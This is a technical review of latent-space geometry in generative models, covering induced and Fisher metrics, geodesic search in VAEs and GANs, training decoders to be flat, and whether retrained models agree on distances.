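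The Fisher metric treats uncertainty differently from the expected metric. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the squared length of a small step is (dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ². The same change in the mean is therefore shorter when σ is larger, because wide distributions overlap more. Suppose the mean of one pixel has to change from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.1 at both ends. If σ stays at 0.1, the path has length 10. If σ can vary freely, the shortest path raises it to 0.37 halfway and has length 5.59. Under the Fisher metric alone, a detour through more uncertain distributions can thus be shorter than a path at constant σ. Shortest paths avoid a gap only if σ rises a lot inside it, since the length added by entering and leaving the gap grows only with the logarithm of σ.

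Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore add an explicit rule for empty regions. They find cluster centres among the training codes, as before, and measure the distance from a code to the nearest centre. As this distance grows, the output shifts gradually from the decoder's learned distribution to one with high uncertainty, such as a normal distribution with a very large σ. They set the number of centres and where the transition occurs by hand.

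Their first experiment compared four VAEs trained on images of the digit 1, using either the Euclidean or the Fisher metric, with or without a variance designed to grow away from the data. In the plots, the two metrics gave similar results, and the variance model made the important difference. With a Gaussian decoder, the Fisher metric therefore still needs a good estimate of uncertainty.

In the second experiment, the codes formed a noisy circle and the decoders output five types of distribution: normal, Bernoulli (yes or no), beta, Dirichlet and exponential. Most of the shortest paths followed the circle. But the decoders were untrained random networks, so the only information about the circle came from the added rule. The experiment shows that the method can find paths for many types of distribution, but not that it discovers the structure of data without help.

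Some paths failed to converge with the Bernoulli decoder. Arvanitidis and colleagues suspect that the added uncertainty was too weak, because a Bernoulli distribution is most uncertain at probability 0.5 and many of the decoder's ordinary outputs were already close to that. The Fisher distances are consistent with this explanation. An output that changes from 0.01 to 0.99 has to pass through 0.5 anyway, so a detour through the uncertain region adds no length. If an output is 0.01 at both ends, moving to 0.5 and back adds 2.74, and no such detour can add more than π. With a normal distribution, the added length has no upper limit because σ can keep growing.

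One VAE was trained on the poses of a walking person, recorded as the directions of 26 bones. Its decoder used von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are bell-shaped distributions on a sphere, so that the bones kept their lengths. The shortest path between two poses followed the cycle of the walk and produced plausible movements, while the straight line crossed an empty region and produced implausible ones. Another VAE modelled which of 60 popular films each of 10,000 people had watched. The shortest path passed through groups of viewers with similar tastes, while the straight line passed through codes that represented no clear preferences. Both results come from a few chosen paths.

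The KL divergence between the decoder's output distributions at neighbouring codes can also be used to estimate the metric itself. For normal and beta distributions, whose metrics are known, the estimates had a relative error below 0.1 percent. At the edge of the walking data, however, some estimated metrics had a negative determinant, which is impossible for a true metric and would make the magnification factor meaningless.

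Arvanitidis and colleagues say the largest practical obstacle is the need for well-calibrated uncertainty, and later work has not removed it. *Intrinsic-Hybrid Latent Diffusion Models for Generative Modeling on Unknown Manifolds* (2026) notes that probabilistic decoders still often extrapolate poorly far from the training data. *Aligning the Unseen in Attributed Graphs* (2026) still fits an RBF network after training the VAE. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) points out that such corrections work only for VAEs whose decoder variance is not fixed. *Curveball Steering* (2026) instead averages the metric over several decoders.

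*Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) takes the opposite approach for data on individual cells. Its method is designed to make the latent geometry Euclidean, so that straight latent lines are the shortest paths. This would also avoid searching for geodesics, which can require a prohibitive amount of computation. In the experiments of *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026), computing geodesics with the decoder's full metric needed more memory than was available, so an approximation that needed less memory replaced it.

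## Straight lines and shortest paths in image generators

Users of image generators often turn one image into another by following the straight line between their latent codes. This line is usually not the shortest path in the decoder's induced geometry, but finding the shortest path requires a search. The search is worthwhile only if the two paths differ clearly in length or pass through different images.

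### Searching for a shortest path

The algorithm of Shao and colleagues represents a path by a row of codes z₀, …, z_N with fixed ends, and minimizes the discrete curve energy

E = (N/2) Σₙ ‖f(zₙ₊₁) − f(zₙ)‖²,

where f is the decoder. Only the codes change, so every image along the path is one that the decoder can produce. The search has four steps:

1. Encode the two images and space the remaining codes evenly along the straight line between them.
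2. Decode all the codes and compute Δₙ = f(zₙ₊₁) − 2f(zₙ) + f(zₙ₋₁) for each code between the ends. It is zero if the decoded point lies exactly halfway between its neighbours.
3. Move each code a small distance in the direction JᵀΔₙ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian at that code. This is gradient descent on E.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the gradient is close to zero.

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the part of Δₙ perpendicular to the surface. The search therefore stops when the path bends only because the surface is curved.

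A path on the trough f(a, b) = (a, b, a²) runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with a single free code, which starts at (0.5, 0.5). The decoded points are (0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1, 1), so Δ = (0, 0, 0.5) and JᵀΔ = (0.5, 0). The free code moves towards larger a and settles at (0.63, 0.5), close to the midpoint of the true geodesic, (0.61, 0.5).

The Jacobian of a large decoder is slow to compute, so Shao and colleagues replace Jᵀ with the Jacobian of the encoder, which is much faster. They state that both versions stop at the same path, but this is true only if the changes that leave the encoder's output unchanged are exactly those perpendicular to the surface. For example, the encoder (x₁, x₂, x₃) ↦ (x₁, x₂) recovers every code on the trough perfectly, but it maps Δ = (0, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0), so the search never leaves the straight line. The same happens with any linear encoder. A perfectly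 trained autoencoder would avoid the problem on its training data because, as Nazari and colleagues note, it would project data points perpendicularly onto the surface. With a real encoder, the path found may be somewhat longer than the true geodesic.

In *Latent Space Non-Linear Statistics* (2018), Kühnel, Fletcher and colleagues avoided the encoder by training a second, small network to predict the metric G from the code. This network also predicts the inverse of G, because inverting an approximate matrix magnifies its errors when some eigenvalues are small. For a model of MNIST digits, tracing a geodesic in 100 steps took about 30 milliseconds instead of 30 seconds.

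### Parallel translation and analogies

The task in an image analogy is to find the image that relates to c as b relates to a. For example, if b is face a with its mouth open, the answer is face c with its mouth open. If the latent space is treated as flat, the answer has the code z_c + z_b − z_a. On a curved surface, the direction from a to b is tangent to the surface at a but generally not at c, so it cannot simply be added at c.

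Parallel translation carries a vector along a path, changing it as little as possible. At each small step, the algorithm copies the vector to the next point, removes the part that sticks out of the surface and restores the vector's original length. On a sphere, unlike on a flat sheet, the result depends on the route. A vector carried from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and back to the pole ends up turned by 90 degrees.

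Shao and colleagues solve an analogy in three steps:

1. Find the geodesic from a to b and note the direction in which it starts.
2. Carry this direction along the geodesic from a to c by parallel translation.
3. Start from c in the new direction and follow a geodesic for as long as the distance from a to b.

The difference between this answer and z_c + z_b − z_a indicates how far the latent space is from being flat.

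### Faces and house numbers

Shao and colleagues first tested their search on a surface with known curvature. They trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on 50,000 points from the saddle (a, b, a² − b²), drawing a and b from a standard normal distribution. Between (−3, −3, 0) and (3, −3, 0), the geodesic was about 35 percent shorter than the decoded straight line. These endpoints are extreme, because only about six of the training points would be expected to have (a, b) at least as far from the origin. But the result shows that the search can find a strongly bent path even with the encoder shortcut.

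They then trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and on SVHN, house-number digits from street photographs. The geodesics were again shorter than the straight lines, but by much less than on the saddle. Analogies that opened a mouth or turned black hair blond looked almost the same with either method. So did averages of 100 faces, apart from subtle differences in colour.

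Shao and colleagues also tested for curvature with multidimensional scaling, which places points in a flat space so that their distances match a given table as closely as possible. If no exact match exists, some eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the table are negative. For 400 faces, the geodesic distances gave negative eigenvalues that were tiny compared with the positive ones. The surface is therefore close to flat, at least among those faces.

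Another test compared how well geodesic and straight-line distances group similar images. The score is one minus the share of the total squared distance that comes from pairs of images in the same group. For faces grouped by hair colour and open or closed mouth, geodesic distances scored 0.778 and straight-line distances 0.764. For house numbers grouped by digit, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021. But distances unrelated to the groups would score about 0.752 for four groups of 100 faces and 0.902 for ten groups of 50 digits. Neither distance groups these images well, so the test provides little evidence about which is better.

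Shao and colleagues conclude that the learned surfaces have surprisingly little curvature, and that straight latent lines are therefore close to geodesics. The second claim does not follow from the first. Consider the decoder

f(a, b) = (a, b + k sin πa),

whose outputs fill an ordinary flat plane. It turns the straight latent line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) into an arch of height k, which is more than 2k long, although its ends are only 1 apart. The support for straight lines comes from the direct comparisons of paths, and these cover one type of network and two data sets, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge.

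### Larger differences in two dimensions

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models*, found much larger differences. They used a variant of the VAE with two latent dimensions and represented each path with a small neural network that outputs a code for every time between 0 and 1. The table gives the lengths for one pair of codes from each of three data sets.

| Data | Straight line | Shortest path found | Saving |
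|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 74.3 | 62.9 | 15% |
| Joint angles of a robot arm | 1.48 | 0.54 | 64% |
| Poses of a walking person | 2.89 | 2.57 | 11% |

The paths also passed through different images. Between the two digits, the straight line crossed four digit classes, while the shortest path crossed only two. For the walking person, the straight line crossed two bands of high magnification where the pose changed abruptly, and the body hardly moved between the bands. In the robot data, an arm moved its hand in a circle, and the shortest path followed the data around the circle.

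In a fourth data set, images of a swinging pendulum, straight lines were shorter than paths along the data under the decoder's own metric. Chen and colleagues therefore altered the metric by shrinking its smaller eigenvalues. With a strong alteration, the average length over 100 pairs was 0.820 for straight lines and 0.319 for the shortest paths, but both lengths were measured under the altered metric.

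Single pairs may not be typical, so Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, tested 1,000 random codes from across the latent space. Their VAE had two latent dimensions and was trained on the digits 2, 4, 5 and 7. They took a step of fixed length from each code in the direction that the decoder stretches most, then adjusted a smooth curve between the two ends to find a shorter path. The new path was on average 10.2 percent shorter than the straight line. They meant this as a worst case, but straight lines may be even less efficient in other directions. Their search can also miss the shortest path, so the true difference may be larger.

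Michelis and Becker write that straight lines can deviate "arbitrarily" from geodesics. The arch shows this in principle, since increasing k makes the straight latent line arbitrarily long while the shortest path stays at length 1. Their experiment measures only how far one trained model departs from the ideal. The improvement over straight lines also varied widely between places in the latent space, and between two VAEs of different sizes tested on the same 20 pairs of images. They therefore warn against judging a generator by a few hand-picked interpolations.

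### Why the results differ

Hauberg argues that the geodesics of Shao and colleagues are nearly straight because their metric leaves out the decoder's uncertainty. This can be only part of the explanation, because Chen and colleagues left it out too, and the digits and the walking person show that the decoder's mean can be enough to make a shortest path avoid a region. The pendulum does fit Hauberg's argument, since there the mean alone did not keep the shortest paths on the data.

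The number of latent dimensions may also matter. The models of faces and house numbers had 32, while all the models with large savings had two. When ten digit classes share a plane, a straight line between two of them often crosses others, but 32 dimensions leave more room to avoid them. None of these studies varied the number of dimensions on the same data, so the effect is uncertain.

Gaps in the data explain more of the pattern. VAE training packs separate classes side by side, so the decoder's output changes quickly at their borders, as Chen and colleagues also point out. A shortest path therefore avoids unnecessary crossings. Faces vary more continuously, so a detour saves less length. House numbers also show ten different digits, but they don't seem to be a counterexample. Their grouping scores were almost exactly what chance would give, so distances in that model hardly depended on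 the digit. Colour and lighting probably changed the images more than the digit's shape did.

*Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models* (2018) extends the clustering results of *Latent Space Oddity* to other data, including images of clothing. With a better model of the decoder's variance, simple distance-based clustering worked well even though the networks had not been trained for clustering.

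Part of the disagreement comes from treating a path's length and its route as the same question. On the trough, the geodesic bends visibly but is less than one percent shorter than the straight line. Between the two digits in Chen and colleagues' example, the geodesic was 15 percent shorter and passed through half as many digit classes. The straight line is often good enough for estimating a rough distance, but when the goal is a plausible transition, even a modestly shorter path can produce very different images.

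The shortest path also depends on the ambient metric. Michelis and Becker placed a simple digit classifier after the decoder and measured path length by the change in its class probabilities. The shortest path then skipped several digits that it passed through under the pixel metric.

### Generators without an encoder

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator learns to turn random codes into images that are hard to detect as generated, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. A standard GAN has no encoder and no output variance, so neither the encoder shortcut nor the uncertainty term applies.

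Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, computed the induced metric for seven kinds of GAN. They used LPIPS as the ambient metric, a distance that compares two images by their activations in a pretrained image classifier and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. The induced metric is G = JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the generator followed by φ, the map from an image to those activations. For large latent spaces, they repeatedly multiplied G by a vector, a method that finds the largest eigenvalues and their directions first, without computing the whole matrix.

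Within one GAN, the eigenvalues typically spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the stretch factors, which are their square roots, differed by a factor of about 300 to 100,000. The table shows how many directions account for 99 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. Its last column compares the metric at different codes. For the eigenvectors at one code, it gives the correlation, on a logarithmic scale, between how strongly the generator stretches those directions at a second code and the eigenvalues at that second code.

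| Generator | Latent dimensions | Directions for 99% | Similarity between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (many kinds of object) | 256 | 10 | 0.93 |
| PGGAN (faces) | 512 | 57 | 0.93 |
| StyleGAN2 (faces), original codes | 512 | 7 | 0.62 |
| StyleGAN2 (faces), intermediate codes | 512 | 153 | 0.89 |

StyleGAN2 appears twice because it converts each code into an intermediate code and then builds the image from the intermediate code. Its intermediate space is more even and more consistent than its original space.

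The differences between the eigenvalues are easy to miss, because a random direction mixes all the eigenvectors. In n dimensions, the variance of the squared stretch along random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. For BigGAN, this makes the standard deviation about 11 times smaller, so most random directions seem to change the image at a similar rate.

If G were the same at every code, all straight latent lines would be shortest paths, even if a step in one direction were a thousand times longer than a step in another. The high similarity of G between codes therefore suggests that straight lines in many GANs are not far from geodesics. This evidence is indirect, because a correlation ignores changes in overall scale. The logarithm also gives the many weak directions as much weight as the few strong ones. Without the logarithm, the correlation for BigGAN falls to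 0.66. In the two-dimensional VAE of Michelis and Becker, by contrast, the most stretched direction varied clearly from place to place.

The strongest directions often corresponded to changes that people can name. In BigGAN they changed an animal's size, its distance from the viewer and the direction of its head, while weaker ones changed the background or shading. In the face models they changed head direction, apparent age and sex. Wang and Ponce showed 185 people image changes from four generators, made along the ten strongest directions, the ten weakest, and random directions perpendicular to the 15 strongest. Participants saw a change 93.5 percent of the time for the strongest directions, 89.8 percent for the random ones and 48.5 percent for the weakest, although the steps in the strongest directions were five to ten times shorter.

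Participants also rated the strongest directions as the most consistent across images, at 6.7 out of 9 compared with 6.4 for random directions, but found the two about equally easy to describe. A direction with a large eigenvalue therefore strongly affects the image, but its meaning is not necessarily simpler than that of other directions.

Training contributes to the inequality among the eigenvalues. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, the eigenvalues became more even and the largest ones shrank. In the trained BigGAN, successive layers amplified the same directions, and shuffling destroyed this alignment. The similarity between codes stayed high in some shuffled networks but fell close to zero in others, so it may partly reflect the architecture.

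The choice of image distance mattered little. For three of the GANs, replacing LPIPS with pixel distance or a standard measure of structural similarity gave metrics whose entries correlated at 0.94 or more with the originals. But in a GAN that generates piano sounds, two common ways of comparing sounds gave a correlation of only 0.53.

Because the metric varies little, its average over many codes is useful throughout the latent space. Wang and Ponce used this average to help find the code that best reproduces a given photograph. For BigGAN, this reduced the LPIPS distance between the target and its reconstruction from 0.189 to 0.162. For PGGAN, it improved reconstructions of real faces but worsened reconstructions of images that PGGAN had generated.

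### Training the latent space to be flat

Another way to avoid searching for geodesics is to train the decoder so that straight lines are close to the shortest paths. This requires G to be nearly the same everywhere. Methods for doing this differ in how much of G they control.

Nazari and colleagues control only the magnification factor. Their geometric autoencoder, designed for plotting data, adds the variance of log det G across each training batch to the usual reconstruction error. This penalty is zero when the magnification is the same at every code. On MNIST, the decoder also stretched different directions more equally than an ordinary autoencoder's did, though the penalty does not require this. The ratio of the larger to the smaller eigenvalue of G averaged 2.5, compared with 100 for the ordinary autoencoder. Training took 39 minutes instead of 24, and reconstruction was somewhat less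 accurate.

Uniform magnification does not guarantee straight geodesics. The arch decoder has a magnification of exactly 1 everywhere, so its penalty would be zero however large k is. The geometric autoencoder makes areas on a latent plot reliable, but distances along straight lines can still be misleading.

A penalty on curvature has a similar limitation. In *On Explicit Curvature Regularization in Deep Generative Models*, Lee and Park (2023) penalized either intrinsic curvature or extrinsic curvature, which also counts the bending of a rolled sheet, to stop autoencoders from fitting noise with a crumpled surface. They compared both penalties with an earlier one that pushes G towards a multiple of the identity matrix. They tested all three on human poses, each given by 75 numbers, using models with eight latent dimensions. The table shows the results when the training poses contained strong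 noise.

| Training | Error on clean poses (× 10⁻³) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.4 | 0.013 |
| G close to a multiple of the identity | 2.44 | 0.035 |
| Low extrinsic curvature | 2.40 | 0.152 |
| Low intrinsic curvature | 2.37 | 0.460 |

All three penalties reduced the error greatly, and their results differ only within the margin of error of about 0.08. Training with the penalty on intrinsic curvature took 35 times as long per epoch as ordinary training because it needs second derivatives and the inverse of G. If a curvature penalty is too strong, the surface becomes flatter than the data and the reconstructions get worse.

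Lee and Park explain that a flat surface can still have distorted latent coordinates, as the arch decoder does. Pushing G towards a multiple of the identity removes both the curvature and the distortion, so straight lines in latent space become shortest paths. However, this constrains the decoder more than penalizing intrinsic curvature alone. On an artificial bowl-shaped surface with strong noise, Lee and Park obtained a more accurate surface with the curvature penalty alone.

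*Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* applies the stricter condition to biology. Its data are counts of the RNA molecules that each gene has produced in a single cell. Biologists often model a cell's development as a straight line in a VAE's latent space, although ordinary training gives no reason for such a line to be a shortest path. The method, FlatVI, pulls back the Fisher information metric from the decoder's distribution over counts and adds the penalty

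‖G(z) − αI‖²,

averaged over the codes of the training data, where the squares of all matrix entries are summed and training also adjusts the scale α.

On simulated data, the latent geometry became approximately Euclidean, and the model recovered the parameters of the count distribution about as well as a standard VAE. On real cells measured at several times, FlatVI improved the reconstruction of how cell populations develop. The penalty also requires computing the decoder's Jacobian during training.

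FlatVI assumes that a single geodesic joins any two cell states and that the data are dense enough for local corrections to flatten the whole space. Its designers consider the first assumption reasonable for processes without cycles, such as a stem cell becoming a specialized cell. In a repeating process such as cell division, the states form a loop, and a straight line between opposite states could cross a region with no cells.

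## Whether retrained models agree on the geometry

If a biologist trains a VAE twice on the same gene-activity data, the two latent plots usually differ. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, show a case in which repeated runs produced similar clusters of cells but arranged them differently, which changed the straight-line distances between cell types. A conclusion drawn from one run about which cell types are close may therefore not hold in another.

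Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if all versions of a model that produce the same distribution of data give that quantity the same value. Latent codes are not identifiable. For example, suppose each code in a two-dimensional latent space is rotated around the origin by 90 degrees times its squared distance from the origin. The round, bell-shaped prior stays the same, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images, so both versions fit the training data equally well. But the code (1, 0) moves to (0, 1) while (2, 0) makes a full circle, so the distance between them rises from 1 to 2.24.

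### Why the induced metric survives a relabelling

Suppose that two decoders f_a and f_b produce the same surface, and that each point of the surface has exactly one code in each latent space. The map A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a then converts the first model's codes into the second's, and f_a = f_b ∘ A. By the chain rule J_a = J_b J_A, so

G_a = J_aᵀJ_a = J_Aᵀ(J_bᵀJ_b)J_A = J_AᵀG_bJ_A.

A small step δ in the first latent space becomes the step J_Aδ in the second. Its squared length there is (J_Aδ)ᵀG_b(J_Aδ) = δᵀG_aδ, the same as in the first space. Because every small step has the same length in both spaces, angles, volumes, curvature and geodesic distances are also the same.

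In one dimension, let the first decoder be f_a(z) = (3z, 4z), and let the second use the code w = z², so that f_b(w) = (3√w, 4√w). Three data points have the codes 1, 2 and 3 in the first model and 1, 4 and 9 in the second. The first latent plot shows them evenly spaced, while the second shows gaps of 3 and 5. The first decoder stretches every step by 5. The second stretches by 5/(2√w), which falls from 2.5 at the first point to 0.83 at the third. Integrating the stretch gives a distance of 5 between neighbouring points in both models. (This relabelling also changes the prior. In one dimension, a fixed bell-shaped prior would allow only a reflection.)

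The magnification factor at a point changes by a factor of |det J_A|, so it is not identifiable, but the total volume of a region of the surface is identifiable.

Syrota and colleagues also argue that straight-line latent distances can be identifiable only if the decoder's surface is flat. Their proof assumes that the straight-line distance must equal the distance along the surface, and the claim is too strong without this assumption. If a model's design forces the first two outputs to equal the code, as in the bowl (a, b, a² + b²), the codes are unique, and so are the straight-line distances between them, even though the surface is curved. Ordinary VAEs have no such constraint, so the practical options are to compute geodesics or to flatten the decoder during training, as *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* does.

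### What the proof assumes

Besides smooth decoders and models that produce the same distribution of data, the theorem has four conditions:

1. The latent space is bounded and includes its edges.
2. Different codes always give different outputs.
3. The decoder's Jacobian has full rank everywhere.
4. All the decoders have the same surface.

The first is harmless because a computer's numbers have a limited range. The second fails for ordinary VAEs because the decoder's surface can pass through itself. Researchers can check the third on a trained model.

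When the data form a loop, retrained models can give different distances between the same two points. A decoder with one latent dimension has to cut the loop somewhere, and two training runs may cut it in different places. On a circle of radius 1, two data points 10 degrees on either side of the first run's cut are 5.93 apart along the curve in that model, but 0.35 apart in a model that cuts the circle on the opposite side.

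Syrota and colleagues state that diffusion models and normalizing flows, which turn codes into data by invertible steps, satisfy the theorem's conditions. In the usual versions of these models, however, the latent space has as many dimensions as the data, so the "surface" is the whole data space. With a Euclidean ambient metric, the geodesic distance between two images is then just their pixel distance, and the shortest path is a fade from one to the other. The theorem still holds, but this geometry doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

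Real training runs also satisfy the last condition only approximately, and the theorem gives no bound on the resulting error. Two surfaces can be close together and still give different lengths. For example, the curve y = 0.01 sin(200x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line but is 68 percent longer. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained decoders agree well enough.

### Averaging over several decoders

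Disagreement between decoders can be used to estimate uncertainty. In *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) train one encoder with several decoders that start from different random weights, and update one randomly chosen decoder on each batch. The decoders' outputs become similar near the training codes but tend to differ farther away. This method doesn't need an RBF network or hand-chosen cluster centres.

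The metric is the average of JᵀJ over the decoders, so differences between their Jacobians add length, just as changes in the decoder's spread do in a VAE. For example, two decoders with slopes of 1 and 5 together stretch a step by a factor of √13 ≈ 3.61, while the average decoder stretches it by 3.

In practice the paths did not follow the data as closely as the team had hoped. They suspect that the decoders agree too much because they all train on the same examples. They therefore changed the energy of a path: for each short piece, the program decodes the two ends with two independently chosen decoders. If Δμ is the change in the average output along the piece, and V₁ and V₂ are the total variances of the decoders' outputs at its ends, the piece contributes

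‖Δμ‖² + V₁ + V₂.

This penalizes uncertain regions more strongly, but it is no longer the energy of a Riemannian metric, because even a piece of zero length adds to the sum. The result also depends on how many pieces the program cuts the path into. For example, if a path of length 10 has a total variance of 0.1 at every point and is cut into 10 pieces, movement contributes 10 to the sum and uncertainty contributes 2. With 20 pieces, the contributions are 5 and 4, so uncertainty counts four times as much relative to movement.

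### Thirty training runs

Both teams tested stability by training each kind of model 30 times from different random starting points and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. For each pair they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the distance across the 30 models divided by its mean.

In 2024, Syrota and colleagues compared geodesic distances from decoder ensembles with those from RBF networks. The 2025 experiments used eight decoders per model and compared ensemble geodesics with straight-line latent distances. In the table, a negative t-statistic means that the ensemble geodesics varied less.

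| Data | Latent dimensions | Compared with | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | RBF geodesics | −16.8 |
| MNIST, all digits | 2 | RBF geodesics | −16.3 |
| Images of clothing | 2 | RBF geodesics | −15.3 |
| MNIST, all digits | 50 | RBF geodesics | −6.5 |
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | straight lines | −8.6 |
| CelebA faces | 64 | straight lines | −22.3 |

The ensemble geodesics were more stable in every comparison. The p-values in both papers are close to 1, which means only that the tests did not reject the null hypothesis that ensemble geodesics vary less. The t-statistics are the evidence for greater stability, because they are large enough to reject the opposite hypothesis easily. They probably overstate the certainty, since all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent.

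The fifth row uses a decoder whose design guarantees that different codes give different outputs. The face model has no such guarantee, although its Jacobian had full rank wherever Syrota and colleagues checked it. So the advantage does not seem to require every condition of the theorem. The experiments are not an exact test of the theorem, since they use the modified energy with independently chosen decoders.

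The geodesic and the straight line between two faces produced nearly the same images, as in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. The gain in stability may therefore come mainly from measuring lengths after the decoder rather than from finding the shortest path. Comparing the results with the decoded length of the straight line would settle this, but neither paper does so.

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, provide indirect evidence of agreement. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different starting points on images of digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They described each image by its distances to a few reference images, measured along decoded straight lines. They then used these distances to find the same image among 10,000 in the other model. Matching was nearly perfect with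 few reference images, and better than matching by the angles between latent codes. Straight lines and true geodesics ranked images by closeness in almost the same way, with rank correlations between their energies of 0.99 for 100 digits and 1.00 for 100 photographs.

### Agreement and correctness

It is easy to make a distance stable if it does not have to be useful or correct. The pixel distance between two test images does not depend on the model, so its coefficient of variation across the 30 models is zero. Syrota and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a distance of 1 between any two different points, which is perfectly identifiable and almost useless. Models can also agree because they share an error. If every decoder bridges the same hole in the data, every retrained model will give the same wrong shortcut.

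Testing correctness requires data whose geometry is known. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas Gaussian processes on restricted domains and point clouds*, used 625 points on a torus. If θ is the angle around the tube, R the distance from the centre of the torus to the centre of the tube and r the tube's radius, the exact magnification factor in the two angles is

r(R + r cos θ).

With R = 2 and r = 1.3 it ranges from 0.91 beside the hole to 4.29 on the outer rim. (The paper's description of its plot has the stretching increase towards the hole, which contradicts this formula.)

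No single flat latent space can cover a torus without cuts or overlaps. When Niu and colleagues mapped the whole torus into one, points overlapped, and a simulated random walk left the surface and crossed the hole. So they divided the torus into eight overlapping pieces, gave each its own two-dimensional latent space, and learned the maps with either Gaussian processes or autoencoders. For the piece they plotted, the Gaussian process gave a magnification pattern with curved contours, similar to the exact one. The autoencoder's magnification varied less smoothly, and its overall pattern "deviates notably from the analytical result".

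The autoencoder may still have learned the right surface. Even a perfect autoencoder could show a different pattern, because each plot uses its own latent coordinates and magnification at a point depends on them. For a fair comparison, Niu and colleagues computed the heat kernel, which doesn't depend on the coordinates. It gives the probability density for a random walk on the surface to arrive at a given point after a given time. The Gaussian process estimates closely matched the exact values. The autoencoder's heat kernel appears in the same plot, but they make no claim about its accuracy. The torus results are therefore good evidence that the Gaussian process metric is correct, but they give only a reason for caution about the autoencoder's metric.

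*Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) proposes a more direct test called geodesic stress, which compares distances between latent codes with the true distances on a known surface such as a torus or a cylinder. The latent distances come from a geometry that the designer builds into the model, not from the decoder's Jacobian. The same test would also work for induced metrics, and it would detect a model that reconstructs its data well but distorts the distances between data points.

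### Which distance between images?

Even if the surface is correct, the distances on it may be wrong, because the theorem takes the ambient metric as given. Most of the experiments use pixel distance, which matches human perception poorly. Syrota and colleagues ask whether they have merely replaced the identifiability problem with the problem of choosing a metric. They reply that most data come with units of measurement, that choosing a metric explicitly makes an analysis more transparent, and that they use the ambient metric only for tiny steps along the surface.

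The reply works well for a robot's joint angles, which have meaningful units, but less well for images, where the fault affects even tiny steps. For example, if a 784-pixel image has black and white stripes one pixel wide, sliding the stripes smoothly sideways by one pixel gives a path of length √784 = 28, the same as fading a completely black image to white.

In *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2021), Arvanitidis and colleagues accept the objection. They write that identifiable distances "need not be particularly useful", and let the analyst design the ambient metric M. The proof still works with G = JᵀMJ, because both decoders use the same M at the same data point. One of their designs is

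M(x) = I/(αh(x) + ε),

where h is close to 1 near the data and close to 0 elsewhere. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, a step far from the data is about ten times as long as the same step near the data. A second design makes M large near examples that the analyst wants to avoid.

The second design was also applied to a pretrained GAN that generates faces, where it made paths through blond hair longer. According to a separate classifier, the shortest path between two faces under this metric avoided blond hair, while both the straight line and the ordinary shortest path passed through it. In a VAE trained on the digits 0 to 3, another designed metric made the path avoid the digit 2. These single examples show that an analyst can steer a path, but not that the new distance is a better general measure of similarity.

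Using a GAN trained on the digits 0, 1 and 2, Arvanitidis and colleagues got slightly higher precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, when they drew codes mostly from places with low magnification. Precision was 0.93 with the designed metric, 0.90 with the Euclidean one and 0.88 when they sampled from the prior. Recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones, was 0.91, 0.92 and 0.98 in the same order.

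The designs also do not fully escape pixel distance. For images, Arvanitidis and colleagues first project the pixels onto the 10 or 1,000 directions in which the data vary most, and then use Euclidean distance there to decide what counts as near. Kim, Puthawala and colleagues (2024), in *(Deep) Generative Geodesics*, remove the latent space altogether and multiply the Euclidean length of a step at x by

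(p₀ + λ)/(p(x) + λ),

where p(x) is the model's probability density. Two models with the same density then agree whatever their codes, without any condition on the decoder. But the analyst still has to choose p₀ and λ. With p₀ = 1, a step where the density is zero is 21 times as long as one where it is 1 if λ = 0.05, but only 1.2 times as long if λ = 5.

### Distances in a network's features

The other common reply is to measure distance by the activations of a trained network, such as with the LPIPS distance that Wang and Ponce used for GANs. This does not always change the paths. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) compares paths between generated faces that minimize pixel distance with paths that minimize distance in the features of a VGG classifier. Both kinds looked blurry and had similar lengths. The two goals overlap because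 keeping pixel changes small also tends to keep feature changes small.

For recognition networks, the choice of distance had a large effect. Yu and colleagues compared four pretrained image networks that differed in design and training method, again using distances to reference images. They used three distances: the cosine similarity of the networks' activations, the Euclidean distance between class scores, and distance in the features of a small added network trained to tell all the training images apart. The retrieval score in the table is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct match, so 1 is perfect. To measure accuracy, they trained a classifier on one network's distances and applied it to another's.

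| Distance | Retrieval, CIFAR-10 | Retrieval, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.129 | 0.221 | 0.907 | 0.549 |
| Class scores | 0.047 | 0.412 | 0.955 | 0.501 |
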